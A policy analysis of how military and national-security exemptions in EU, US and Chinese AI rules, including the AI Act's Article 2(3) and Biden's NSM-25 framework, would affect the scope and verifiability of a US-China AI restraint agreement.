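# Military and national-security exemptions in US and European AI rules, and what they imply for AI agreements with China

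## Whose AI programs an international agreement would cover

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through laws and administrative rules written for companies, civilian agencies and consumers. These rules often exempt military, defence, intelligence or national-security activity. The European Union, the United States and China all have such exemptions, or arrangements with much the same effect.

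Military and national-security exemptions matter abroad as well as at home because Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI risks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in the spring of 2026 to open talks on AI safety. A week before their September meeting in Washington, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that top American officials doubted whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. The meeting produced a plan for a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither would restrain either country's AI work. An agreement that went further would contain a restraint commitment, which is a state's promise, legally binding or not, to limit the development or use of some kind of AI. Its drafters would have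 to decide whose programs the promise covers.

### The Chinese problem

Western analysts usually raise this question about China. They worry that Beijing could promise restraint through its diplomats and regulators while its security services and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, carried on as before.

China's AI rules come from ministries and regulators. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which cover chatbots and similar services offered to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), six other bodies joined it: the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The Ministry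 of Public Security runs the police, so part of the security apparatus helps write the rules, but no military body was among the issuers.

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission. The Commission used to share responsibility for defence with the State Council, China's cabinet. A revised National Defense Law gave the Commission overall responsibility from January 2021, according to JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021). There are formally two commissions. The Party's Central Committee selects one and the National People's Congress, the legislature, selects the other, according to the Asia Society's guide to China's military institutions. The same people usually sit on both.

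Gregory Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the Pentagon twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of military AI. Both times, he writes in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2022), the Chinese side refused to put the subject on the agenda, even though Chinese officials were publicly calling for such discussions. Allen attributes this partly to China's constitutional structure. The foreign ministry belongs to the government, while the military belongs to the Communist Party, which makes it hard for the ministry to speak for the military with authority.

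China's delegations to AI talks fit his account. China and the United States held their first intergovernmental AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese readout, carried by Geopolitechs, a publication on Chinese technology policy, lists the foreign ministry, four economic, technology and internet agencies and the Party's foreign affairs office, but neither the defence ministry nor the PLA. The Chinese participants in talks with Britain a year later also came from civilian bodies, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Even at an international summit on military AI, a foreign ministry arms-control official led China's delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Still, attendance lists are weak evidence. The American participants in Geneva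 came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department, with no mention of the Pentagon, but that doesn't show that an American president cannot bind the Pentagon.

Rank is probably the better explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 study of the agencies on both sides, argues that the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, standing and budget to direct the PLA, the police or even the economic planners. The commerce ministry, which also takes part in talks, cannot make them comply either. The military has its own route to the leadership. Since 2018, groups under the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm have watched for commercial breakthroughs and connected them to military users. China's closest counterpart to a government AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development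 Association, is a network of existing institutions and does not itself test models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

The Asia Society study finds a similar problem in Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, has more experience testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) than any other part of the US government, but it has no power over the models' release. The agencies with national-security authority mostly lack its expertise.

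Xi can still make promises on the PLA's behalf, because he is China's president and also chairs the Central Military Commission. In 2024 he agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 he agreed with Trump that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). It is less certain what happens below Xi, and outsiders have little evidence to go on. Stokes's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, described China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy".

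### The matching fact about the West

A Chinese negotiator could ask the US and Europe the same question. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, sets policy for national-security uses of AI. A later president can replace it without congressional approval, as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum.

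If an agreement followed these domestic boundaries, each party would leave out its own military and intelligence programs. This reciprocal exemption would apply to the PLA, the Pentagon and Europe's intelligence services.

### Exemption, separate regime and treaty obligation

People discussing these gaps often conflate three different legal situations. Suppose a country passes a law requiring developers to test powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities before anyone deploys them.

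Exempting the air force from a law removes that law's duty only for the air force. Other laws or the air force's own orders may still require it to test its models.

A defence ministry that writes its own testing rules for the air force has created a separate regime. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapon systems first issued in 2012, is an example. Such a regime may be stricter or looser than civilian law, but it differs in who writes it, who checks compliance and who can change it. It also gives foreign governments no rights, so China could not complain of a breach if the Pentagon loosened its directive.

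A treaty obligation is a promise by one state to others. The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify a failure to perform.

The party to a treaty is the state, and in international law an army is one of the state's organs, so its conduct counts as the state's own. If France promised by treaty to test all its powerful models and the French air force did not, France could not answer that the AI Act leaves its air force alone. The United States could not plead NSPM-11, and China could not plead that its AI measures cover only services to the public. An appeal to the Party's command of the PLA would fare no better, because Article 27 covers constitutional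 arrangements as well as ordinary statutes. (The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. The principle is older than the text, however, and lawyers working under the League of Nations had already endorsed it.)

Under Article 46, the one narrow exception to Article 27, a state can contest its own consent to a treaty if giving it manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on the power to make treaties. This objection concerns who signed, and it would rarely succeed because the convention treats heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as able to conclude treaties for their countries. The Chinese foreign minister's signature on a treaty could therefore legally bind the PLA. The PLA might still not comply, and Article 27 does not provide for inspections.

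Article 27 also protects only what the parties promised. Under Article 31 they must read a treaty in good faith and according to the ordinary meaning of its terms, so if they agreed that it covers only civilian laboratories, work in a military laboratory does not breach it. States are free to exclude military work, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI places matters of national defence outside its scope. That exemption is part of what the parties agreed, so Article 27 does not override it.

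Article 27 also does not cover promises that are not treaties, and the American and Chinese leaders have so far made only non-treaty promises about AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the November 2026 understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The worry about the civilian side and the PLA is stronger for political promises like this one, because no agreed text settles whom they cover.

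### Limits on use and limits on development

How an exemption weakens an agreement depends on what the agreement restricts. A limit on use forbids people from using AI systems in certain ways. The standard example is a rule that no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes several similar proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University added that the two governments need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise they could use the same words to justify quite different degrees of autonomy.

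A limit on development applies earlier, when the system is being made. One form would cap the amount of compute, or processing capacity, that anyone may use for a single training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty modelled in part on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposes a more sweeping limit. Its first article bars each party from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence "by any means". That wording applies to the whole state, with no exception for its armed forces.

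Only the armed forces that operate nuclear weapons could hand the launch decision to a machine, so a promise not to do so would be empty if it exempted the military. Such an exemption would make most other limits on the use of AI in war meaningless too, because they apply only to the bodies it would exempt.

A training ceiling with a military exemption would still limit commercial laboratories, which could slow the field and reduce some risks. But a defence ministry could buy the same chips, hire the same engineers and train a larger model than any company was allowed to. This is leakage, the movement of restricted activity from programs an agreement covers to programs it exempts. If the parties wanted the ceiling because they feared that nobody could control a sufficiently capable model, a military model above it would defeat the purpose.

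Leakage is a particular danger because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Stokes gives examples from China. Commercial drone companies have shown a world-class ability to fly AI-dependent swarms, and the PLA could quickly adopt their techniques. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair is much the same for an airline and an air force. Data and image recognition from domestic surveillance probably help the PLA's own systems. China's policy of military-civil fusion also seeks to put selected private technology to military use, though Stokes adds that its scope in practice is ambiguous. American AI companies also cooperate closely with the US government, and the Asia Society study observes that this can strengthen Beijing's belief that they are becoming part of the national-security state.

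Inspectors can usually recognize a tank or missile program as military by looking at the product. They cannot do this with a general-purpose AI model, because the same model can draft contracts in one office and sort intelligence reports in another. Whether work is covered or exempt then depends on the customer or the declared purpose, and a government can change either with a new contract.

Governments can also choose limits that suit them. Allen noted that China's 2016 and 2018 position papers at the United Nations supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them. China could keep to that position and still build the weapons. He also noted that Chinese arms companies, some owned by the military, were already exporting products they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy.

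### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether the exemptions are alike. They are similar in their wording, since the main AI rules in Europe, the United States and China do not cover military or intelligence programs. Some consider this similarity superficial because exempt programs in Europe and the United States are still subject to checks from courts, legislatures, a free press, and officials who can refuse an order or report it. Their opponents reply that secrecy weakens all of these checks, and that a foreign government cannot rely on checks it cannot observe.

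The second dispute is over how an agreement should treat militaries. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao, writing from the Chinese side of the debate, proposes that both countries mark off the sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible, keep those areas from growing, and work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles and best practices. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler take nearly the opposite view in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026). They call military AI the most tractable issue between the two countries because both want to avoid an accidental war. The draft treaty on superintelligence would bind everyone, including soldiers.

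Answering the first dispute does not settle the second, but it affects how much an exemption would disadvantage the United States. Stokes and Remler expect sceptics to object that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and they concede that Beijing has a poor record on the two countries' 2015 cybersecurity deal. If Western oversight makes a hidden military program harder to run, a reciprocal exemption gives China more freedom than it gives the United States. If oversight makes little difference in secret work, the exemption is roughly even, and each side has the same reason to fear what the other is training under it.

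## What European AI rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that police forces and border agencies use, and separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. These rules bind public authorities as well as companies, so they would also apply to armies and intelligence services without the exemption in Article 2(3).

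### The three paragraphs of Article 2(3)

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the clause as legislators adopted it in 2024. Under its first paragraph, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and cannot affect member states' powers over national security. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state as its "sole responsibility". The exemption applies whichever body a state entrusts with the work, including a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

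The second paragraph concerns purposes and attracts most of the argument about the clause. It exempts AI systems in so far as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Again, the type of organisation does not matter. The civil-liberties group Statewatch points out in *Automating Authority* that the Act does not apply when police officers use a system for a national-security purpose. The Act probably does apply when an air force uses AI to screen applicants for office jobs, because that is hard to describe as an exclusively military purpose.

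The Act normally applies to companies outside the EU if people inside it use what their systems produce. The third paragraph makes an exception when the output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national-security purposes. An American company could analyse satellite images in Virginia and send the results to the Polish army without having to comply with the Act.

Recital 24 justifies the military and national-security exemptions on partly different grounds. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves.) Both exemptions rest on Article 4(2). For military and defence uses, the recital adds that national and common EU defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI systems in the use of lethal force. For national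 security, it cites the operational needs of the work and the national rules that govern it.

Armed forces must still follow international law. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. They doubt that this law restrains much, because tribunals enforce it years after a violation, if at all. It also deals mainly with how armies fight. It does not limit the size of the models a defence ministry may train, so the recital's alternative framework does little to restrict development.

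The rules for intelligence services' use of AI depend on what each country has enacted. Constantino and van der Linden give the example of the Netherlands, where the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 lets the services use algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order. The act also requires accurate data, trustworthy models and human involvement. These requirements resemble the AI Act's articles on human oversight and accuracy, so the Dutch public may lose little protection through the exemption. But the AI Act sets no common minimum for countries whose services have a worse record, which is Constantino and van der Linden's main complaint.

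### A surveillance system that changes hands

The recital also covers military systems that are later used outside the army. Suppose a company builds a camera network with face recognition for an army, which uses it to spot intruders around its bases. Because the purpose is exclusively military, the Act applies to neither the company nor the army, though the company may have to meet the army's own technical standards.

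A year later the army lends the system to the border police. Under Recital 24, the Act covers a military system as soon as someone uses it, "temporarily or permanently", for another purpose such as law enforcement or public security, so even a loan of a few weeks is enough. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the border police are responsible for compliance and must check the system before the new use begins. They may also take on the heavier duties of a "provider", normally the company that developed the system, because they have changed its purpose to a high-risk one.

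Most of those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements, and those for biometrics, law enforcement and border control now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places has applied since February 2025. It covers only law enforcement and has exceptions for cases such as missing persons and terrorist threats. Statewatch interprets the ban as excluding border control. On that reading, the ban would apply when officers used the cameras to find a wanted smuggler, unless an exception covered the search, but not when they were only controlling migration.

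The Act would not apply if the border police used the cameras solely for national security, for instance to look for foreign saboteurs. Frontex, the EU's border agency, could not use this exemption. The European Commission considers the activities of Frontex and Europol, the EU police agency, to be covered by the Act. This is consistent with Article 4(2), which reserves national security for the member states.

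Finally, the company sells the product to a city that wants to monitor its main square. The company now offers the system for both military and civilian purposes, so under the recital it falls within the Act. The company must bring it into compliance, and the city has its own duties as the user. In one of the Commission's examples, even a municipality's trial of face recognition on volunteers during carnival must meet the Act's requirements, unless the municipality uses one of the Act's special testing schemes.

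The army can keep using its copy without being subject to the Act. If an intelligence service bought the civilian version from the company and used it to gather intelligence, that use would also be exempt, even though the Act had covered the product until then.

A system developed for the military loses its exemption when it enters civilian use, but the check comes late. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data, trained the models or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX fears that systems developed under military conditions will fall short of civilian standards. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, answers that defence systems already have to meet procurement,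 certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". He is right that military AI has rules, but a certificate that a camera works at an army base is weak evidence of how often it will misidentify shoppers.

EU funding is making this kind of transfer more likely. Besliu describes two projects under the European Defence Fund, the EU's budget for military research. FaRADAI, worth €18 million, involves the German company Hensoldt and develops AI for military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, worth €13.5 million and led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also develop dual-use AI. Hensoldt has said that nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Besliu found no public account of internal controls at either company that would keep military data and tools out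 of civilian products.

No single EU institution can follow these systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is for research and development and "does not go further than that". The member states decide what to buy and how to use it. This would complicate an international agreement, because Brussels could not account to a foreign government for European military AI, even for the systems it helped to pay for.

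### General-purpose models

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", while two other paragraphs of the same article, both about research, refer to "AI systems or AI models". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text keeps this difference. The difference matters because the Act treats systems and models as different things. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model is a component and becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

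Read literally, the exemption does not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. A company that markets a large language model in the EU would have to meet them even if a defence ministry were among its customers. For the riskiest models, these duties include managing risks from the model's autonomy. The literal reading is also practical, because the developer needs to assess such a model only once, whoever its customers are.

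However, a government that had commissioned a secret model for its intelligence service could reasonably argue that a demand from Brussels for the technical documentation interfered with its national-security competences. The first paragraph of Article 2(3) is not limited to systems, and it protects those competences "in any event", against the whole Act.

Neither the Commission nor the academic commentary settles whether the national-security exemption covers models as well as systems. The Commission's guidelines discuss the exemption only for systems. Constantino and van der Linden also write about systems, though they observe that large language models can be very useful for military purposes. Only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The literal reading is probably stronger for a model on general sale, and the competence argument is stronger for a model that a company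 builds for one intelligence service.

The dispute hardly matters for a model that a defence ministry trains and keeps for itself. The duties on models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a ministry that keeps its model does not supply it to anyone. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, for companies as well as governments. An international ceiling on training compute would therefore require a kind of rule that the AI Act lacks even for civilian laboratories.

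### How governments widened the clause

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, exempted only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia added national security later that year, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. Its compromise text exempted systems "exclusively for military or national security purposes". ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* compares the two versions. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the Slovenian presidency presented its text to the governments' telecommunications working party on 30 November 2021. France took over the presidency in January and began by discussing that text.

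France then defended the clause most strongly. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 internal documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of the 18 November 2022 meeting, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the governments' negotiating position of 18 November included the exemptions because a number of member states wanted them.

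The European Parliament resisted but gave way. An unnamed participant on its side told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it". Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 after a day-and-a-half session. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reported that a group of countries led by France were still trying to change parts of the text before the ambassadors' vote in February 2024.

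The leaked minutes are good evidence that France led this campaign, but France did not invent the clause. The Slovenian draft included the words "national security" a year before the French ultimatum, and governments with quite different politics backed them. The police campaigned separately, and Statewatch obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for "important changes" in the governments' position. Those changes mostly concerned the Act's rules for police, such as those on biometric identification, rather than Article 2(3).

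The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) tried to stop the addition. With EDRi, Access Now and other groups, it argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will serve only national security, because developers don't build one tool for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. ECNL cited Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally a national-security product but was allegedly also used by law-enforcement bodies, with widespread human rights abuses. ECNL feared that governments could revive banned systems by labeling them as national security.

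ECNL wanted the military exemption to cover only operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also wanted to replace the blanket exemption for national security with a case-by-case test of necessity and proportionality. The legislators adopted neither idea. Under Recital 24, a product that a company sells for both policing and intelligence must comply with the Act, which partly addresses ECNL's objection. But the intelligence service may still use the product in ways that the Act forbids to the police.

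Nothing since has narrowed the clause. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain it but are not binding. The Omnibus changed deadlines, added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and reorganised supervision, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Article 2(3).

### The Court of Justice and national security

The main legal objection to the clause comes from *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 Court of Justice judgment that predates the Act. The case concerned national laws that required telecommunications companies to keep customer data for security purposes. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because Article 4(2) left national security to them. The Court held that member states may define their essential security interests, but "the mere fact" that a measure protects national security does not make EU law inapplicable.

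The Court also defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. In later cases it held that road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security.

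In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, uses this judgment to criticize Article 2(3). As she reads it, the Court left only purely governmental activity outside EU law. Once a state obliges private companies to act in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies and the Court can review the state's action. Article 2(3), by contrast, exempts the activity no matter who carries it out. She regards the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation, so she thinks it should prevail over the clause. She adds that governments had put an almost identical clause into a draft privacy regulation in 2021, in response to the judgment.

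Governments reply that Article 4(2) makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU law on AI has no authority to regulate it, whether a state uses its own officers or hires a company. Recital 24 adds that security work has special operational needs and that national rules already cover it. Intelligence agencies buy much of their technology, so an exemption that didn't cover private suppliers would be of very little use to them.

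Vogiatzoglou's argument may go further than the judgment does. The Court was interpreting an existing EU privacy law that already covered telecommunications companies, and it would not let governments escape that law by invoking national security. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislators wrote the exemption. A ruling that Article 4(2) does not make EU law inapplicable does not imply that the EU must regulate everything it could. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more cautiously that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. On that view, the exemption was a political choice, and Recital 24 overstates its constitutional necessity. The Court could still read the exemption narrowly if a case came before it.

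The harder problem in practice is distinguishing national security from public security, because the Act covers police work for public security. According to the Court, a threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general, permanent risk of unrest or crime. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company cannot apply this test when it puts a product on the market, since it doesn't know what threats its customers will face. Terrorism and cyberattacks can be threats to either national or public security. Until a court rules, the Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to apply the test, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ.

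Maggiore and colleagues take the pessimistic view that police with national-security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. That would be hard to justify under the Court's definition, because an ordinary protest does not threaten to destabilise a country's basic structures. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told them that the exemptions would have little effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured. She said that oversight usually begins after the violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

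EU data-protection law fills part of the gap. It also exempts national security, but the Court's limits apply to that exemption. Vogiatzoglou argues that if an intelligence service feeds its AI system data that an internet provider collected, data-protection law applies even though the AI Act does not. She identifies two kinds of national-security system that neither law covers: those that process no personal data, and those that process only data about people outside the EU. These could include the systems that another government would worry about most, such as models that recognise foreign tanks or find weaknesses in foreign networks.

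### The Council of Europe convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, concluded the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Because the convention is a treaty between states, its exemptions are closer than anything in the AI Act to what an agreement with China might contain.

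Article 3 treats national security and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". (Vogiatzoglou cites this clause as Article 3(1).) The exemption is optional, and it applies only if the activities are consistent with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the party's "democratic institutions and processes".

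Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The wording follows the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work, so the negotiators had little room to do otherwise.

The drafters had more discretion over national security. The December 2023 draft, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, exempted only "essential" national-security interests, but the final text omits "essential". Vogiatzoglou finds the wide exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, has no such exemption. Under that treaty, a government may restrict privacy for national security, but it must show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society, and the person affected can take the case to the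 European Court of Human Rights.

Older human rights duties still apply despite the exemption. The AI convention's explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights and the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights. A French intelligence program could therefore fall outside both the AI Act and the AI convention and still be unlawful. But these duties protect individuals from abuse by the state, so they would give Beijing no ground to complain about the size of a French military model.

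The AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It binds only those that ratify it, and takes effect only after five signatories have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

The EU signed in its own name, and it might sign a later agreement with China the same way. But it has no army, and its member states have kept control of national security. An AI agreement meant to cover European armed forces and intelligence services would therefore need the signatures of France, Germany and the other member states.

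## What American AI rules leave out and what governs instead

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the government's own use of AI are mostly executive orders and memoranda, in which a president or the White House budget office instructs federal agencies. Since 2020 these documents have separated AI in "national security systems", a legal category, from the rest of the government's AI.

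### A definition written for cybersecurity

Congress defined "national security system" in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, part of a law on protecting the government's computers. *National security system*, a glossary entry from the federal standards institute NIST, reproduces the wording. To qualify, a system must be used or operated by a federal agency, or by a contractor or other organisation acting for it, and must meet one of six tests. A system meets one of the first four if its function involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The fifth covers any other system "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". The sixth covers systems that are protected at all times by the procedures for classified information.

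Routine administrative systems, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, do not qualify under the fifth test but can qualify under another. For example, a payroll system for undercover officers would qualify if it stayed classified at all times.

The definition applies to individual systems, regardless of which agency owns them. It usually excludes software the Pentagon uses to sort job applications but includes a classified network at the State Department. Unlike the AI Act's exemption, the American definition does not require an "exclusively" military or security purpose. A system that supports both intelligence work and civilian administration can therefore be a national security system, while its European equivalent would probably have to comply with the AI Act.

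A general-purpose model can be exempt in one use and covered in another, for instance if the Army runs it on a classified planning network and also in an unclassified office. Limits on development would be hard to apply under an international agreement with the same exemption, because nobody could tell whether a training run was covered until someone had decided where the finished model would be used.

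Agencies identify their own national security systems, which is not always easy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity order signed on 12 June, requires every agency to keep an inventory of these systems and sets up a working group to "deconflict" how civilian agencies distinguish them from their other systems. The U.S. Code's *National security systems*, section 3557 of the same title, makes each agency head responsible for protecting the information in the agency's own systems, following standards issued "as directed by the President".

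Congress drew this line to divide responsibility for computer security. Presidents later used it to divide responsibility for AI.

### Two sets of rules, 2020 to 2025

President Trump signed the first of these documents, Executive Order 13960, in December 2020. The order set principles for agencies' use of AI outside national security, according to *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025). Their AI was to be safe, secure and resilient, transparent, accountable, and "responsible and traceable". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had their own ethical principles.

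Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went much further. It invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make private AI developers report to the government. But it too left national-security AI to a separate document. As the law firm Covington explains in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), section 4.8 required White House national-security officials to prepare a memorandum that would guide the adoption of AI for national security and address how adversaries might use AI.

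The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for civilian AI first. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, set out how agencies should manage the risks of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, but it excluded national security systems. Those systems had no equivalent government-wide rules for the next seven months.

NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, supplied rules for national security systems through a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework stated that either M-24-10 and its successors or the framework itself would govern all federal use of AI, so on paper their exemption no longer left a gap.

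Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which put more weight on rapid adoption and again left out national security systems. NSM-25, which the revoked order had called for, remained formally in place for more than sixteen months after the revocation. That is weak evidence that agencies complied with it, because, as Shaw pointed out before the inauguration, a president could informally tell agencies to stop implementing parts of the memorandum without publishing anything.

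Some civilian AI rules also influence military purchasing. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-26-04, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, but OMB encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for these requirements in October 2026.

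### What Biden's framework prohibited and required

NSM-25 was as much a plan for adopting AI as for restraining it, and most of the restraints were in the framework. Shaw counts more than 80 required tasks for agencies, many of them about computing power, recruitment and protection against foreign spies. The memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024, in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents). It also had a classified annex.

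Six of the framework's nine prohibited uses concerned individuals. Agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. They could not use it to unlawfully suppress speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits. They could not use it to infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone, or to detect emotions without a lawful and justified reason, such as looking after the health of consenting government staff. They also could not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status or asylum claim.

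The other three prohibitions concerned war and intelligence. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had rigorously tested the system and had it supervised by trained staff responsible for such estimates. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. And they could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

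The list was less strict than it looks. Two of the prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and the ones on casualty estimates and intelligence reports set conditions that an agency could satisfy. None of the nine limited how capable a model an agency could build, so in an international agreement they would all have been limits on use. The framework also did not govern basic and applied research, unless it was meant to develop a particular application for the agency.

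A second category, "high-impact" uses, was lawful but required precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, national security, international norms, human rights or safety. The framework presumed that a use was high-impact if it involved tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, or significantly influencing immigration decisions. The presumption also covered work on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone might unintentionally make into weapons, malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight, and finished intelligence analysis produced by AI alone.

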